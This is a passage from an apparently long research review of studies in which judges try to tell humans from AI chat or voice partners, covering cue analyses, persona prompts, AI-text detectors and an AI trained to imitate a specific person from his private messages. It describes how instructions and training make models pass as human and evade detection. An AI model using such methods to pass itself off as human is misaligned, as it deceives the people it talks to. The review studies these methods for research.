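Yan and colleagues compared every pair among 1,148 teammates. Pairs with similar messages tended to have the same true identity (a correlation of 0.455), but they were no more likely to receive the same verdict (about 0). Pairs with similar ratings for humanness and trust were more likely to receive the same verdict (0.247). The researchers conclude that people relied on their general impression of a teammate. That may well be right, but this correlation is weak support for it, because rating how human someone seems is nearly the same task as deciding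 whether they are human.

### Sixteen traits from the three-party transcripts

Word counts can't capture traits such as humour or impatience. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque looked for broader traits in the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party tests. They kept the 557 games in which both conversations had at least 50 words. Judges in these games picked the human 54.6% of the time.

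The researchers asked GPT-5 to read each pair of conversations, pick the human and state what had helped it decide, because they found the judges' own explanations inconsistent and very often wrong. GPT-5 was right 65% of the time and produced 2,735 statements. Software grouped similar statements together, and a language model condensed the groups into 32 traits, such as "uses lowercase texting style".

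GPT-5 then read each conversation again and rated from 1 to 5 how well each trait described the witness. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to these ratings, this time to predict whether the witness was human. The formula was right about 77% of the time on conversations it hadn't seen, and reducing it to the 16 traits with the largest weights made almost no difference. These are the 16 traits, in shortened form:

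| Pointed to a human | Weight | Pointed to a machine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.37 | Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |
| Small typos, uneven punctuation | 0.71 | Niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| Lowercase | 0.47 | Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Simple personal reasons for choices | 0.34 | References to the immediate context | −0.36 |
| Building on the other person's message | 0.31 | Casual, playful humour | −0.31 |
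| Impatience, ending the chat quickly | 0.26 | Emojis and playful spellings | −0.25 |
| Admitting ignorance | 0.12 | Slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
| | | Direct answers about oneself | −0.19 |
| | | Staying on topic | −0.18 |

With everything else equal, one extra point for brief, casual replies nearly quadrupled the odds that the partner was human, while an extra point for typos doubled them and one for idiomatic phrasing halved them.

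The right-hand side of the table is surprising because nine of the 16 traits received negative weights, although GPT-5 had suggested all of them as signs of a human. Some of these nine closely match the persona prompt used for nearly half of the machines in these games, which included instructions to use slang, be a little humorous and ask questions back. As with the chatty teammates, a habit that people see as human can become a sign of a machine once it is in the machine's instructions.

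### Why a single weight can mislead

The weights in the table are not reliable as separate tips, such as "distrust anyone who uses slang", because each describes what happens when one trait changes and the other 15 stay fixed. In real conversations, these traits change together. A witness who uses more slang usually writes shorter, more casual messages too. If a witness scores one point higher on both traits, the weights add up to 1.37 − 0.22 = 1.15, which makes the odds that the witness is human about three times as high. Slang could therefore be more common among the humans even though its own weight is negative. The negative weight means only that, among witnesses who are equally brief and casual, those who use more slang are less likely to be human.

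When traits overlap this much, the formula can divide the credit between them in more than one way. Slightly different games could shift weight from "lowercase" to "typos", for example, without making the total less accurate. The smallest weights could even change sign. *HAL* warns that the negative weights make individual traits harder to interpret and that the weights are not a universal measure of humanlikeness.

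The ratings came from GPT-5, so "natural, idiomatic phrasing" means phrasing that GPT-5 rated as natural. The formula also pools six kinds of machine, from ELIZA to GPT-4.5 with a persona. Brevity's large weight may be mainly due to the longer messages written by models without the persona. Models with the persona were instructed to use fewer than five words in most replies, so brevity may be much less useful for telling a person from a model that follows this instruction.

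The researchers tried the formula on a separate set of medical conversations, 73 with GPT-3.5 as the patient and 73 with one of 13 human actors. The conversations with humans generally scored higher, with an AUC of 0.907, so the traits were useful outside the Turing test. But the conversations with humans still averaged −1.66, which the formula translates into a 16% chance that the patient was human. The formula ranked the conversations well, but its original cut-off would have labelled the patient a machine in most of the conversations with humans. This may be because patients have fewer chances to send emojis or type in lowercase when talking to a doctor. The test was also easy in one respect, because that study wasn't designed to test whether GPT-3.5 could pass for a human.

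### Does training a model on the traits make it seem more human?

In the second half of *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque trained models to show more of these traits to test whether people respond to them.

The researchers had several language models play 1,800 invented patients, seven times each, and scored the conversations with the 16-trait formula. They then paired conversations about the same patient where one scored clearly higher, and trained seven models to prefer the higher-scoring one. One of the seven, Qwen2.5-14B, had also produced some of the conversations, and they later tested it on people. After training, the largest change in Qwen2.5-14B was that its replies were briefer and more casual.

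In the human test, 69 people played doctors. Each talked to two chatbot patients side by side and said which seemed more human, with the option of a tie. Over 326 comparisons, counting a "likely" choice as three-quarters of a win and a tie as half, the results were:

| Model | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 227 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 207 | 54% |
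| GPT-4o-mini | 218 | 34% |

The training probably helped, but the evidence for this is modest, although the researchers describe the result as a clear improvement. Both the trained and untrained versions of Qwen beat GPT-4o-mini, so the effect of training has to be judged by comparing the two versions with each other. The totals in the table imply that they met only about 108 times. The researchers also calculated Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, which imply that the trained version would win about 55% of such meetings. A sample of 108 can't reliably distinguish 55% from 50%.

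The test also can't show whether the trained model would pass for a human, because no people took part as patients. Judges had to choose which of two chatbots seemed more human.

Afterwards, 55 participants described how they had decided. Twenty-four mentioned how natural the conversation was, 22 mentioned brevity, 18 mentioned recognisable AI habits such as long dashes, and 17 mentioned excessive politeness or formality. Another 14 said they relied on intuition. Brevity is one of the few cues supported by several kinds of evidence, since it pointed to humans in the Turing test transcripts, it increased most in training, and judges said they used it.

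### Which stated reasons went with correct verdicts?

Another way to find good cues is to group the judges' verdicts by the reason they gave and see which group was right most often. In the three-party study, Jones and Bergen found that judges were right most often when they cited how a witness handled questions ("Witness B always asks question back") or a witness's lack of knowledge, as when a judge chose a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know".

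The second result fits the likelihood ratios in the previous section. Surprisingly, the cue still worked even though so many of the machines had instructions not to show off their knowledge. Jones and Bergen point out that following such instructions is difficult, since the model must pretend not to know what most people don't know.

Both results match the weights in *HAL*, where admitting ignorance pointed to a human and asking follow-up questions pointed to a machine. The two analyses used the same games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

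ELIZA, which keeps turning the user's words into questions, may also account for much of the first result. Judges who faced ELIZA were right 77% of the time, so any reason judges gave mainly against ELIZA would look accurate, even if it didn't help them identify GPT-4.5. To test this, researchers would have to compare reasons among games against the same machine, but that would leave few games for each reason, especially lack of knowledge, which judges seldom mentioned.

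Judges' explanations were less informative in the group chats. Yan and colleagues sorted participants' comments into eight topics and found that the odds of a wrong verdict were about the same for most of them. The clearest exception was comments about the particular teammate, where the odds were 68% higher. Participants in the group chats had not been questioning their teammates, so they may have had less chance to see anyone dodge a question or fail to answer one.

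### What the persona hides from people and from software

The overall accuracy of 54.6% in the 557 games suggests that judges were nearly guessing, but it is an average of two very different results. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave what is evidently the same set of games to various programs, which had to pick the human from the transcripts. They also compared games in which the machine had a persona with games in which it didn't:

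| Judge | All 557 games | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, during the game | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |

Judges were fairly good at spotting machines without a persona but did worse than chance against machines with one. This pattern holds when the shorter games are included. Across all 1,023 games, the judges' accuracy was 70% without a persona and 35% with one.

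Claude Opus 4.6 was almost always right when the machine had no persona, so those transcripts contained plenty of cues that people missed. The persona removed most of this advantage, but Opus was still right 59% of the time, which is better than chance. People were right only 40% of the time in the same games.

Like people, models can read the cues backwards. GPT-3.5, an older model, was right in only 39.9% of all the games, too far below half to be chance. Hager and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally did better, with some exceptions.

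The newer models may have had an unfair advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic released them after the models they were judging, so their training data may have included text by those models, as Hager and colleagues point out. Jones and Bergen's transcripts had also been public since 2025. But a model that had memorised the answers should have done well whether or not the machine had a persona, and these models did not.

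The best judge was GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, which picked the human in 89.4% of games. Hager and colleagues describe it as relying on how predictable the text is. Language models write by choosing words that are likely to come next, so text that another model can easily predict probably came from a machine. The persona made little difference to GPTZero. A model can follow instructions to use slang and leave out full stops while its word choices stay statistically typical of a language model.

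This method works poorly against ELIZA. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time in those games, while Opus and GPT-5.5 were right every time. A programmer wrote ELIZA's stock phrases in the 1960s, so they lack the statistical patterns of a language model's text, even though they sound mechanical. Without the ELIZA games, GPTZero's accuracy rises to about 93%. An older detector of the same type, DetectGPT, scored only 46%.

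GPTZero was most accurate when given only the witness's messages. It classified 77% of single conversations correctly and did better with pairs. The 16-trait formula had similar accuracy on single conversations, so it might have reached about 85% if it had compared pairs, as the human judges did.

Word counts were much less useful in the Turing test transcripts than in the group chats. A classifier trained on word frequencies in witnesses' messages was right 47% of the time, no better than guessing. The group chats had only two kinds of agent, and the formula applied to them used ten broad features. The Turing test had six kinds of machine, and the classifier had thousands of separate words to consider but only a few hundred games to learn from. DistilBERT, a small language model that Hager and colleagues trained on the full conversations, reached 78%, so the transcripts did contain patterns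 to learn, but a list of suspicious words could not capture them.

The most reliable cue to a machine with a persona, the predictability of its words, is one of the hardest for a human judge to use. Nobody can calculate the probability of each word while chatting, and a predictable sentence need not look strange to the reader. Hager and colleagues also analysed the programs' mistakes but chose not to publish a detailed list of the cues, because developers could use it to tune programs to this benchmark.

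## Do experience, better questions or more time help judges?

Judges miss useful cues, so they might do better with other questions, more practice or longer conversations. Researchers have mostly looked at what successful judges had in common and have rarely assigned judges different methods, which makes it hard to tell what helped.

### Which questions went with correct verdicts?

Judges in the 2024 two-party study were right in about 60% of all conversations. Jones and Bergen found that those who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time, and those who asked about human experience 75%. In the 2023 public test, judges did best when they wrote in a language other than English, tested the witness's sense of humour or asked about human experience. They did worst when they asked about opinions, daily activities or the weather.

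A random stranger probably doesn't speak the judge's second language, but a language model may, so a fluent answer in that language suggests a machine. Asking about the weather helps little, because the judge usually can't check the answer.

The ranking changed in the three-party study. The most accurate judges made odd remarks or tried to override the model's instructions, while questions about human experience were among the least successful. Jones and Bergen suggest that these questions are easy for models because their training data contain so much writing about experiences such as being in love. But GPT-4's training data surely contained plenty of such writing too, and judges who asked the same kind of question in 2024 were highly accurate. Either the newer models had become better at answering, or one of the results was partly due to chance.

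The 78% accuracy for questions about logic or maths may be due to luck, because few judges asked them. In 2024, only about 52 judges asked anything about knowledge or reasoning. Even if all 52 had asked about logic or maths, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 87%, and with fewer judges the range would be wider. The researchers also compared more than a dozen types of question, and the highest of many noisy figures is usually an overestimate.

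ELIZA can't do sums, so it may have made maths questions look more useful than they are against a language model. But only a quarter of the conversations were with ELIZA, and judges identified it as a machine 78% of the time. Doing so every time would have raised overall accuracy by only about five points, so ELIZA probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

Judges chose their own questions, so a question may look effective only because skilled or already suspicious judges ask it. In the three-party study, undergraduates were more accurate than Prolific judges with all but one type of question, so accuracy depended on more than the type of question.

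Jones and Bergen propose instructing judges to use particular techniques, which would solve this problem if the researchers assigned the instructions at random. They would need about 350 judges per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%.

### Does practice help?

The best evidence that practice helps comes from the 2023 public test, where judges who had played more games were more accurate. After each round, the website revealed whether the witness was human, so judges could learn from their mistakes.

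Jones and Bergen report that 47% of participants played only once and 88% played fewer than four games. People who were good at the game may have been more likely to continue, which would make experienced judges look better even if nobody had improved. The researchers' analysis allowed the effect of practice to differ between judges, but one or two games provide very little evidence of whether someone improved.

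Experienced judges also had easier opponents on average, because Dragon, the most successful version of GPT-4, played mostly against first-time players. To remove this difference, we can compare first games and later games with the same witness. The figures for later games are approximate, because they come from subtracting first games from the published totals:

| Witness | Judged human in judges' first games | Judged human in later games |
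|---|---|---|
| Human | 63% of 308 | 68% of 485 |
| GPT-4, Dragon | 51% of 709 | 43% of 146 |
| GPT-4, November | 43% of 87 | 28% of 359 |
| GPT-4, Sierra | 38% of 37 | 40% of 53 |
| GPT-4, Quebec | 31% of 36 | 38% of 56 |
| ELIZA | 15% of 39 | 24% of 132 |

Experienced judges were somewhat better at recognising people, and November fooled them much less often. They did no better against the last three machines, although the samples are small. So the practice effect isn't only due to easier opponents, but it could still arise because better judges stayed longer.

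Judges may also have learnt to recognise a particular character rather than machines in general. Quebec and November had the same persona and differed only in temperature, so judges who had learnt to recognise November should have recognised Quebec too. They don't seem to have, but 36 first games are too few to be sure.

Judges in later studies had less chance to learn. Those in the 2024 study played once, and those in the three-party study played four rounds without feedback. The number of games completed there was related to accuracy among the Prolific judges but not among the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest letting judges practise with feedback to find out whether they can learn to detect AI.

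### Does it help to know about language models?

Judges in the public test who said they knew something about language models were more accurate than those who said they knew nothing. The difference between knowing a little and knowing a lot seemed to matter less.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because five-sixths of the witnesses were machines. A judge who always answered "machine" would have been right 83% of the time, so the knowledgeable judges may have scored higher just because they were more suspicious. Suspicion can't fully explain the effect of practice, since experienced judges also became better at recognising people.

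Jones and Bergen repeated the analysis with d′, which separates ability from suspicion, and wrote that the results were much the same, but the effect of knowledge was no longer statistically significant (p > 0.1). This second analysis was weak, so it doesn't show that knowledge is useless. A person who played only one game, against a machine, had never judged a human, so the formula used a default value for the missing half. Their d′ was either 0.67 or −0.67, depending on a single verdict.

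The 2024 study found no relationship between judges' knowledge and their accuracy, though older judges did slightly worse (p = 0.025). In the three-party study, age, knowledge and frequent use of chatbots had no consistent effect, and the 15-minute replication found no effect of any of them. The undergraduates' estimates of their own accuracy were related to their real accuracy, but the Prolific judges' estimates were not.

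Based on these studies, ordinary familiarity with chatbots is unlikely to help judges much. The studies provide little evidence about experts, because few participants were experts and most questions about participants' knowledge had only a few possible answers.

### What does live questioning add?

In a displaced Turing test, judges work only from finished transcripts. Rathi and colleagues first tried this in 2024 with 500 transcripts from the public test, half of them with human witnesses. Each of 109 undergraduates read 50 transcripts. They were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the people who had held the conversations.

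Live questioning may account for this large difference, but the two groups of judges may also have differed in other ways. The live judges had come to the website through social media, while the readers were psychology students.

For the 2025 replication, Rathi and colleagues recruited everyone from the same student population. In the live part, 111 students completed 616 games with people, GPT-4o or ELIZA, and 50 other students then read 50 transcripts each. The gap shrank to four points. Readers agreed with the live judge's verdict 68% of the time, up from 55% in the first study. This may be because students have similar ideas about how people and machines write.

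The researchers also ran an inverted Turing test, in which a language model is the judge. They gave GPT-4o the same transcripts. The last column of this table is calculated from the other figures:

| Judge | Humans judged human | Machines judged human | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live judges | 71% | 40% | 64% | 0.81 |
| Transcript readers | 73% | 47% | 60% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 75% | 49% | 0.73 |

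Live judges were slightly more accurate than readers overall, but only because they were better at identifying machines; they were no better at recognising people. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, though the study wasn't precise enough to rule out a benefit of about 12 points.

Live judges can ask what they like, follow up on suspicious answers and see how long each reply takes. They may also pay more attention. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the judges may not have known what to ask, or that the models may be good enough to withstand questioning.

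Comparing live judges with transcript readers doesn't show that questioning is useless, because readers saw the live judge's questions and the answers, even though they couldn't choose what to ask. If a judge had exposed a machine with a clever question, everyone who read that transcript would have benefited. To measure the value of questioning, researchers could assign some judges to probe and others to make only small talk, then compare the transcripts.

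GPT-4o scored only 49% because it answered "human" for 81% of the transcripts, when nearly two-thirds of the witnesses were machines. Its d′, which measures sensitivity to the difference between humans and machines, was about the same as the readers', although Rathi and colleagues conclude that the model was less sensitive than people. A stricter cut-off for answering "human" would probably have made it about as accurate as the students.

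The models that acted as judges in the 2024 study had a different problem. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%. A bias towards one answer can't explain these results, because half the witnesses were human and always giving the same answer would have been right about 50% of the time. GPT-4 was taking signs of a human as signs of a machine, and vice versa. It judged only 34.8% of the people to be human, compared with 70.9% of the conversations with the best GPT-4 witness.

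GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58% when it judged 50 transcripts in a row and could look back at the earlier ones and its own verdicts, even though nobody told it which answers were right. The student readers in that study also improved slightly as they went along (p = 0.041), and many said they had stopped looking for formal writing and begun to distrust excessive slang. They may have noticed that the same few machine characters kept appearing. The students in the 2025 study showed no such improvement, so the evidence that judges can learn without feedback is weak.

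### Judges and witnesses with a shared background

Undergraduates in the three-party study picked the human in 61% of their rounds, compared with 47% for the Prolific judges, and did better than those judges against each of the six machines. Jones and Bergen suggest that common ground explains the difference, but they haven't shown that undergraduates succeeded by asking about campus life.

In a three-party test, accuracy can be higher because the judges are better or because the human witnesses are more convincing. Undergraduates filled both roles in one experiment and Prolific workers filled both in the other, so we can't separate these explanations. Students may be convincing witnesses for any judge, for instance because they write more casually.

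Researchers could investigate the students' advantage by having students and Prolific workers each judge witnesses from both groups. If common ground matters, student judges should do especially well when the human witness is a fellow student and lose much of that advantage when the witness is a Prolific worker. If students are simply better judges, they should do well with both kinds of witness. If they are simply more convincing witnesses, Prolific judges should also find them easy to recognise as human.

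### Do longer conversations help?

In the five-minute three-party games, judges were more accurate in longer conversations against LLaMa but less accurate in longer ones against ELIZA. Judges could stop early, so those who recognised ELIZA at once had no reason to continue, and the longer games were left to judges who were still unsure. The ELIZA result therefore probably doesn't mean that extra time made judges worse.

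The 15-minute replication avoided this problem by making everyone stay to the end. The closest comparison is between Prolific judges who faced the same machines for five or 15 minutes. LLaMa and ELIZA both won less often in the longer games. Neither drop is convincing alone, but together they suggest that judges did about ten points better with more time (p ≈ 0.02). However, the experiments used different participants and took place at different times.

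Even if the benefit is real, judges couldn't reliably identify the human when the machine had a persona. Judges who exchanged more messages in their 15 minutes did no better than those who exchanged fewer. Conversations lasting an hour or several days could give different results.

### Why did two other tests catch the machine almost every time?

Two three-party tests of older models had very different results from Jones and Bergen's. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each judge used two laptops, one for each witness, and could talk for as long as they liked. Of the 37 judges, 36 identified the machine.

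The researchers also ran Turing's original party game. In that game, 16 of 37 judges identified the man correctly, which is consistent with guessing. GPT-4-Turbo was therefore a far worse impostor than the men by Turing's comparison.

Restrepo Echavarría ran a smaller test of ChatGPT-4, with ten games and different judges and witnesses. The judges were right in nine. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, but the judges' true accuracy could still be as low as about 56%. They said they had recognised the machine because it answered more intelligently than the person, as one would expect if it didn't try to hide what it knew. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, argues that the data are too limited and the criteria too rigid to conclude that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test.

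Temtsin and colleagues say they reached a different conclusion because their games had no time limit. Their conversations with the machine averaged about 14 minutes, and very few of their games ended within five minutes. But time can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and LLaMa passed in 15-minute games when given a persona.

Their own analysis found no effect of duration on accuracy, but this doesn't establish whether more time helps either. Only one judge failed to identify the machine, so there were almost no errors to relate to duration. Judges also decided when to stop, as they could in the five-minute games.

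The instructions are a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at the university, but also to answer "in formal language", with frequent grammatical errors and in at most two sentences. Judges in other studies often gave formality as a reason for suspecting a machine, and formal writing full of mistakes is odd. The researchers also told the model to wait before answering, but a language model can't time its own replies. Unless the software added a delay, its replies may have arrived suspiciously fast.

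Undergraduates also judged Jones and Bergen's machines, which allows a closer comparison:

| | Temtsin and colleagues | Jones and Bergen, without persona | Jones and Bergen, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
| Style instructions | formal, with errors | none | casual, with slang |
| Time | no limit | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Judges | university community, mostly students | undergraduates | undergraduates |
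| Correct verdicts | 97% of 37 | 83% of 54 | 31% of 107 |

Most of the difference between 97% and 31% appears between the last two columns, where the judges and the time limit were the same, so the model and its instructions can explain that part. The remaining 14 points could come from the extra time, the judges or how the researchers ran the test, but with samples this small they could also be partly due to chance.

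The judges in New Zealand may have had some advantages. They shared a university with the human witnesses, and they practised using the two laptops before the game. But their practice partner was a program that gave a few stock replies, which would have taught them little about GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers also excluded people from computer science and philosophy, so the judges' success wasn't due to AI expertise.

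A direct test would be to repeat the New Zealand experiment with two sets of instructions, the original formal ones and Jones and Bergen's persona, keeping everything else the same. If accuracy fell from 97% to near 50% with the persona, the instructions would explain most of the gap, even with unlimited time. If it stayed above 90%, the judges or the conditions would matter much more than the evidence so far suggests.

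## Do judges use the same cues in group chats, in speech and with people they know?

In most of the experiments by Jones and Bergen and by Rathi and colleagues, judges had only a stranger's typed messages, so it makes sense that they talked so much about writing style and personality. Researchers have since tested people who read a group discussion, hear a voice, or know the person they are looking for. Style and personality come up in all of these settings, but judges who know the other person, or share a room with them, can also check what that person knows.

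### Reading other people's discussions

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) took real Reddit discussions and replaced every comment with one written by GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 70B. They kept the same users and reply structure and told the model to match the length of each original comment. They then showed 203 people from Prolific about six pairs of threads each, with the real and artificial versions side by side. Participants picked the human thread 61% of the time, a d′ of about 0.40. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama (56%).

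Afterwards, participants explained how they had recognised the AI. The researchers analysed only the responses of the 58 people who had been right at least 80% of the time, hoping that they would name reliable cues. Style came up in 82.5% of these responses, content in 49.1%, and format, such as the length of comments, in 17.5%.

Most of those 58 high scorers could have been lucky rather than especially good judges, so their reasons may be no better than anyone else's. If all 203 people had a 61% chance of being right on each of six pairs, about 51 would get five or six right.

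The paper is also inconsistent about which feature of style judges mentioned most. The text gives 49.1% for tone (a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour), but the table gives 49.1% for formality (comments that sounded polished or robotic) and only 12.3% for tone. The table is probably right, because the text's next figure, 21.1% for formality, is the table's figure for typos and slang, as if the labels in the text had slipped by one row. If so, these judges complained much more about formality than about tone.

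Some of them complained about things the researchers had tried to prevent. Fourteen per cent mentioned length, although the models were supposed to match the human word counts. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that the models' comments felt long because they put less information into the same number of words. Another 19% mentioned conformity, including agreeing too much with other users, although the researchers had prompted the models not to agree explicitly.

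Judges can use excessive agreement among speakers as a cue in a group, but not in a conversation with one witness. The cue may be unreliable, since the people with undisclosed AI teammates were no better at spotting supportive agents than contrarian ones.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the 2025 preprint of a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, also had judges read finished conversations. They collected 510 text conversations between two people, two machines, or one of each, usually with 24 messages. The nine models included older ones such as Blenderbot and ChatGPT-3.5. In a separate word-association task, people and models gave a one-word response to a cue word, and judges decided who had produced it. The d′ values here come from the published percentages:

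| What judges saw | Humans judged human | Machines judged human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 66% | 53% | 0.34 |
| A person talking to a machine | 68% | 44% | 0.62 |
| Two people, or two machines | 64% | 57% | 0.18 |
| A single associated word | 58% | 53% | 0.13 |

Judges were better at telling humans from machines when a conversation contained one of each. The choice of models doesn't seem to explain this, because it also happened with a single model, Blenderbot, which judges took for a human 67% of the time when it talked to another machine but 49% of the time when it talked to a person. Zhang and colleagues think judges are more accurate when they can compare two speakers. A person in the same conversation gives the judge an example of how people write about that subject.

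Judges in the word-association test had almost no style to go on, since a single word has no punctuation or tone, and they could barely tell who had produced it. This fits the idea that they normally depend on style, but one word also contains far less evidence of every other kind. The words still contained some evidence, since Zhang and colleagues report that in their tests simple machine-learning programs did much better than people.

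### Hearing a conversation

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested speech-to-speech systems, AI systems that people talk to aloud. Twenty-eight people recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with nine systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English or Chinese. The study also used scripted dialogues read entirely by text-to-speech programs, and conversations between people. In an online game, 397 listeners heard these recordings and gave 2,968 verdicts on whether the second speaker was human.

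The listeners judged 70% of the people human but only 16% of the speech-to-speech systems. This gives a d′ of about 1.5, which means these systems were easier to recognise as machines than ELIZA was in text. No system had a pass rate above 31% in either language. The text-to-speech programs did better, at 36%, although their voices were also artificial. Their scripts came from real conversations or from GPT-4o, which was instructed to include fillers such as "um", whereas the speech-to-speech systems had to respond to a person in real time. Li and colleagues conclude that voice quality isn't the systems' only problem.

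The systems might have done better with a persona refined through repeated tests, like the one Jones and Bergen used. In some conversations the researchers asked them to play a friend or a taxi driver and to sound human, but didn't give them such a persona. But listeners would have had more cues in an unedited call. The researchers evened out the pauses between turns and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which most systems couldn't handle.

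Thirty-six graduate students rated the recordings on 18 dimensions, from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (human-like). The systems scored nearly as well as people for remembering what had been said, being coherent and pronouncing words correctly. They did much worse on prosody (the rhythm, intonation and stress of speech) and rarely hesitated or made breathing sounds. They expressed too little natural emotion in their words and even less in their voices. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too much, and spoke as if they were writing. These last two faults resemble complaints about text chatbots, while the faults in prosody are new.

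These ratings are not fully independent, because three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed the students' work and changed 29% of the ratings, by about two points on average. Someone who knows that a speaker is a machine may well hear its voice as flat. The high scores for coherence are more convincing, because this bias would have lowered them.

The ratings are also evidence of cue validity, not cue use, because Li and colleagues didn't test which ratings predicted the 397 listeners' verdicts.

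They did check whether systems that reason better sound more human, but they compared only four systems. The correlation between reasoning benchmark scores and pass rates was 0.05, but the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.96 to 0.96, so the result isn't evidence either way.

Listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. But they may only have been more suspicious, like the knowledgeable judges in the 2023 public test. Two-thirds of the test recordings had a machine as the second speaker, so a listener who always answered "machine" would have scored about 67%. Zhang and colleagues found that their 33 AI experts were better at recognising machine responses, but these experts may also only have been more suspicious.

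### "Um" in a scam call

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, studied voices in simulated scam calls, such as a warning that the listener's bank account has been compromised. They wrote four scripts and had both human speakers and synthetic voices perform each one in a calm and an urgent style, producing 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds each. Twenty-two people listened to all the clips and labelled each one "human", "AI" or "uncertain".

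Bhatti and colleagues estimated a d′ close to zero, which means the listeners couldn't tell the voices apart. They also describe the listeners' 37.5% accuracy as below chance, which is misleading because they counted every "uncertain" as a wrong answer and then compared the total with 50%. The d′ estimate is a better summary, and there is no good evidence that listeners systematically got the voices the wrong way round.

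Many listeners said they judged a voice to be human because of pauses, stumbles, breathing or words such as "um". The researchers had scripted the same hesitations for the human and synthetic versions, so an "um" could not help listeners tell them apart in this experiment. They also added breathing or background noise to the synthetic voices where the software allowed it, so a breath could even have been evidence that a voice was synthetic.

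Hesitations in the script can't fully explain the verdicts, though. If listeners had relied only on them, they should have judged the two versions of each script alike, but the most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Unless this pattern is due to chance, delivery must also have mattered. Listeners described some of the human recordings as monotonous or too flawless. The human speakers were two men from Prolific reading aloud, while the researchers had adjusted the synthetic voices to remove unnatural emphasis. The result could also reflect peculiarities of the four voices used, two human and two synthetic.

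The content of a call can also affect the verdict. One listener was certain that a clip was AI because they assumed the bank used an automated voice for customer service. In terms of Bayes' rule, this listener started with high odds that the speaker was a machine, so the voice would have had to sound very human to change their mind.

### Recognising a friend

When the judge knows the person being imitated, an impostor has to pass for that particular person, not just for a human.

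*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats with a friend who behaves naturally and another person who imitates that friend. The researchers first tried it with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. The players chatted for up to ten minutes about problems such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. Judges identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is compatible with guessing.

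In interviews afterwards, participants described cues from writing style, personality and biographical facts. Most groups relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of how conscientious or outgoing someone was. They rarely mentioned age, background or personal values. But the rules disqualified anyone who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic, so this doesn't show that people prefer style to facts when free to ask about both.

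Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that close friends are easier to recognise but also better at imitating each other. In the closest group, every judge was wrong, while in the next two closest every judge was right. However, each group played only three rounds, and judges who guessed would get all three right or all three wrong in about one group in four.

The researchers then built an AI system to imitate their lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and could search ten years of his private messages. They also gave it a personality profile, a description of his writing and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that one of the players was an AI:

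| The two players | Judge chose the AI | Judge chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| AI and a friend, both imitating the author | 7 | 3 |
| AI imitating the author, and the author himself | 7 | 13 |

Neither result is distinguishable from guessing. The AI may imitate him better than his friends do and still be less convincing than the real man, but showing this would take many more rounds.

Of the seven judges who chose the AI over the author, five cited writing style and four cited personality. Other judges found the imitation overdone, noticing too many emojis, the same greeting three times, and "let's gooooo" at the start of a chat, when the author usually saves it for the end. One judge grew suspicious when the player didn't respond to being called incompetent, because the real author would have pushed back. A stranger might have considered all of this normal for a casual young man. These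 judges were comparing the messages with the author's own way of writing, so they could notice when a phrase he often uses appeared at the wrong moment.

Shared memories also helped judges. One judge correctly picked the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party together. The AI saw the same exchange but didn't take up the subject. In another chat, it brought up an exhibit in a New York museum, and the judge wasn't sure the author had ever been to New York.

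### Why shared knowledge needs a judge who can check it

The value of a personal detail as a cue depends on what the judge can verify and what an impostor has been able to find out. A mention of a trip to New Orleans is strong evidence for a friend who was there, but weak evidence for a stranger, who can't distinguish a real memory from a trip invented by a language model. Suppose the friend asks where the party was, and that, to use invented numbers, the real person would answer correctly 95% of the time and an impostor with no inside information 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a correct answer is then about 48. If the impostor can search the person's old messages and answers correctly 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.6.

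Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, that supports the first part of this. Its researchers also built imitations from one volunteer's private messages. The imitations failed to convince people who knew him but did far better with strangers.

The undergraduates who may have used their common ground in the three-party test had a weaker version of the same advantage.

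### Pupils looking for their doubles

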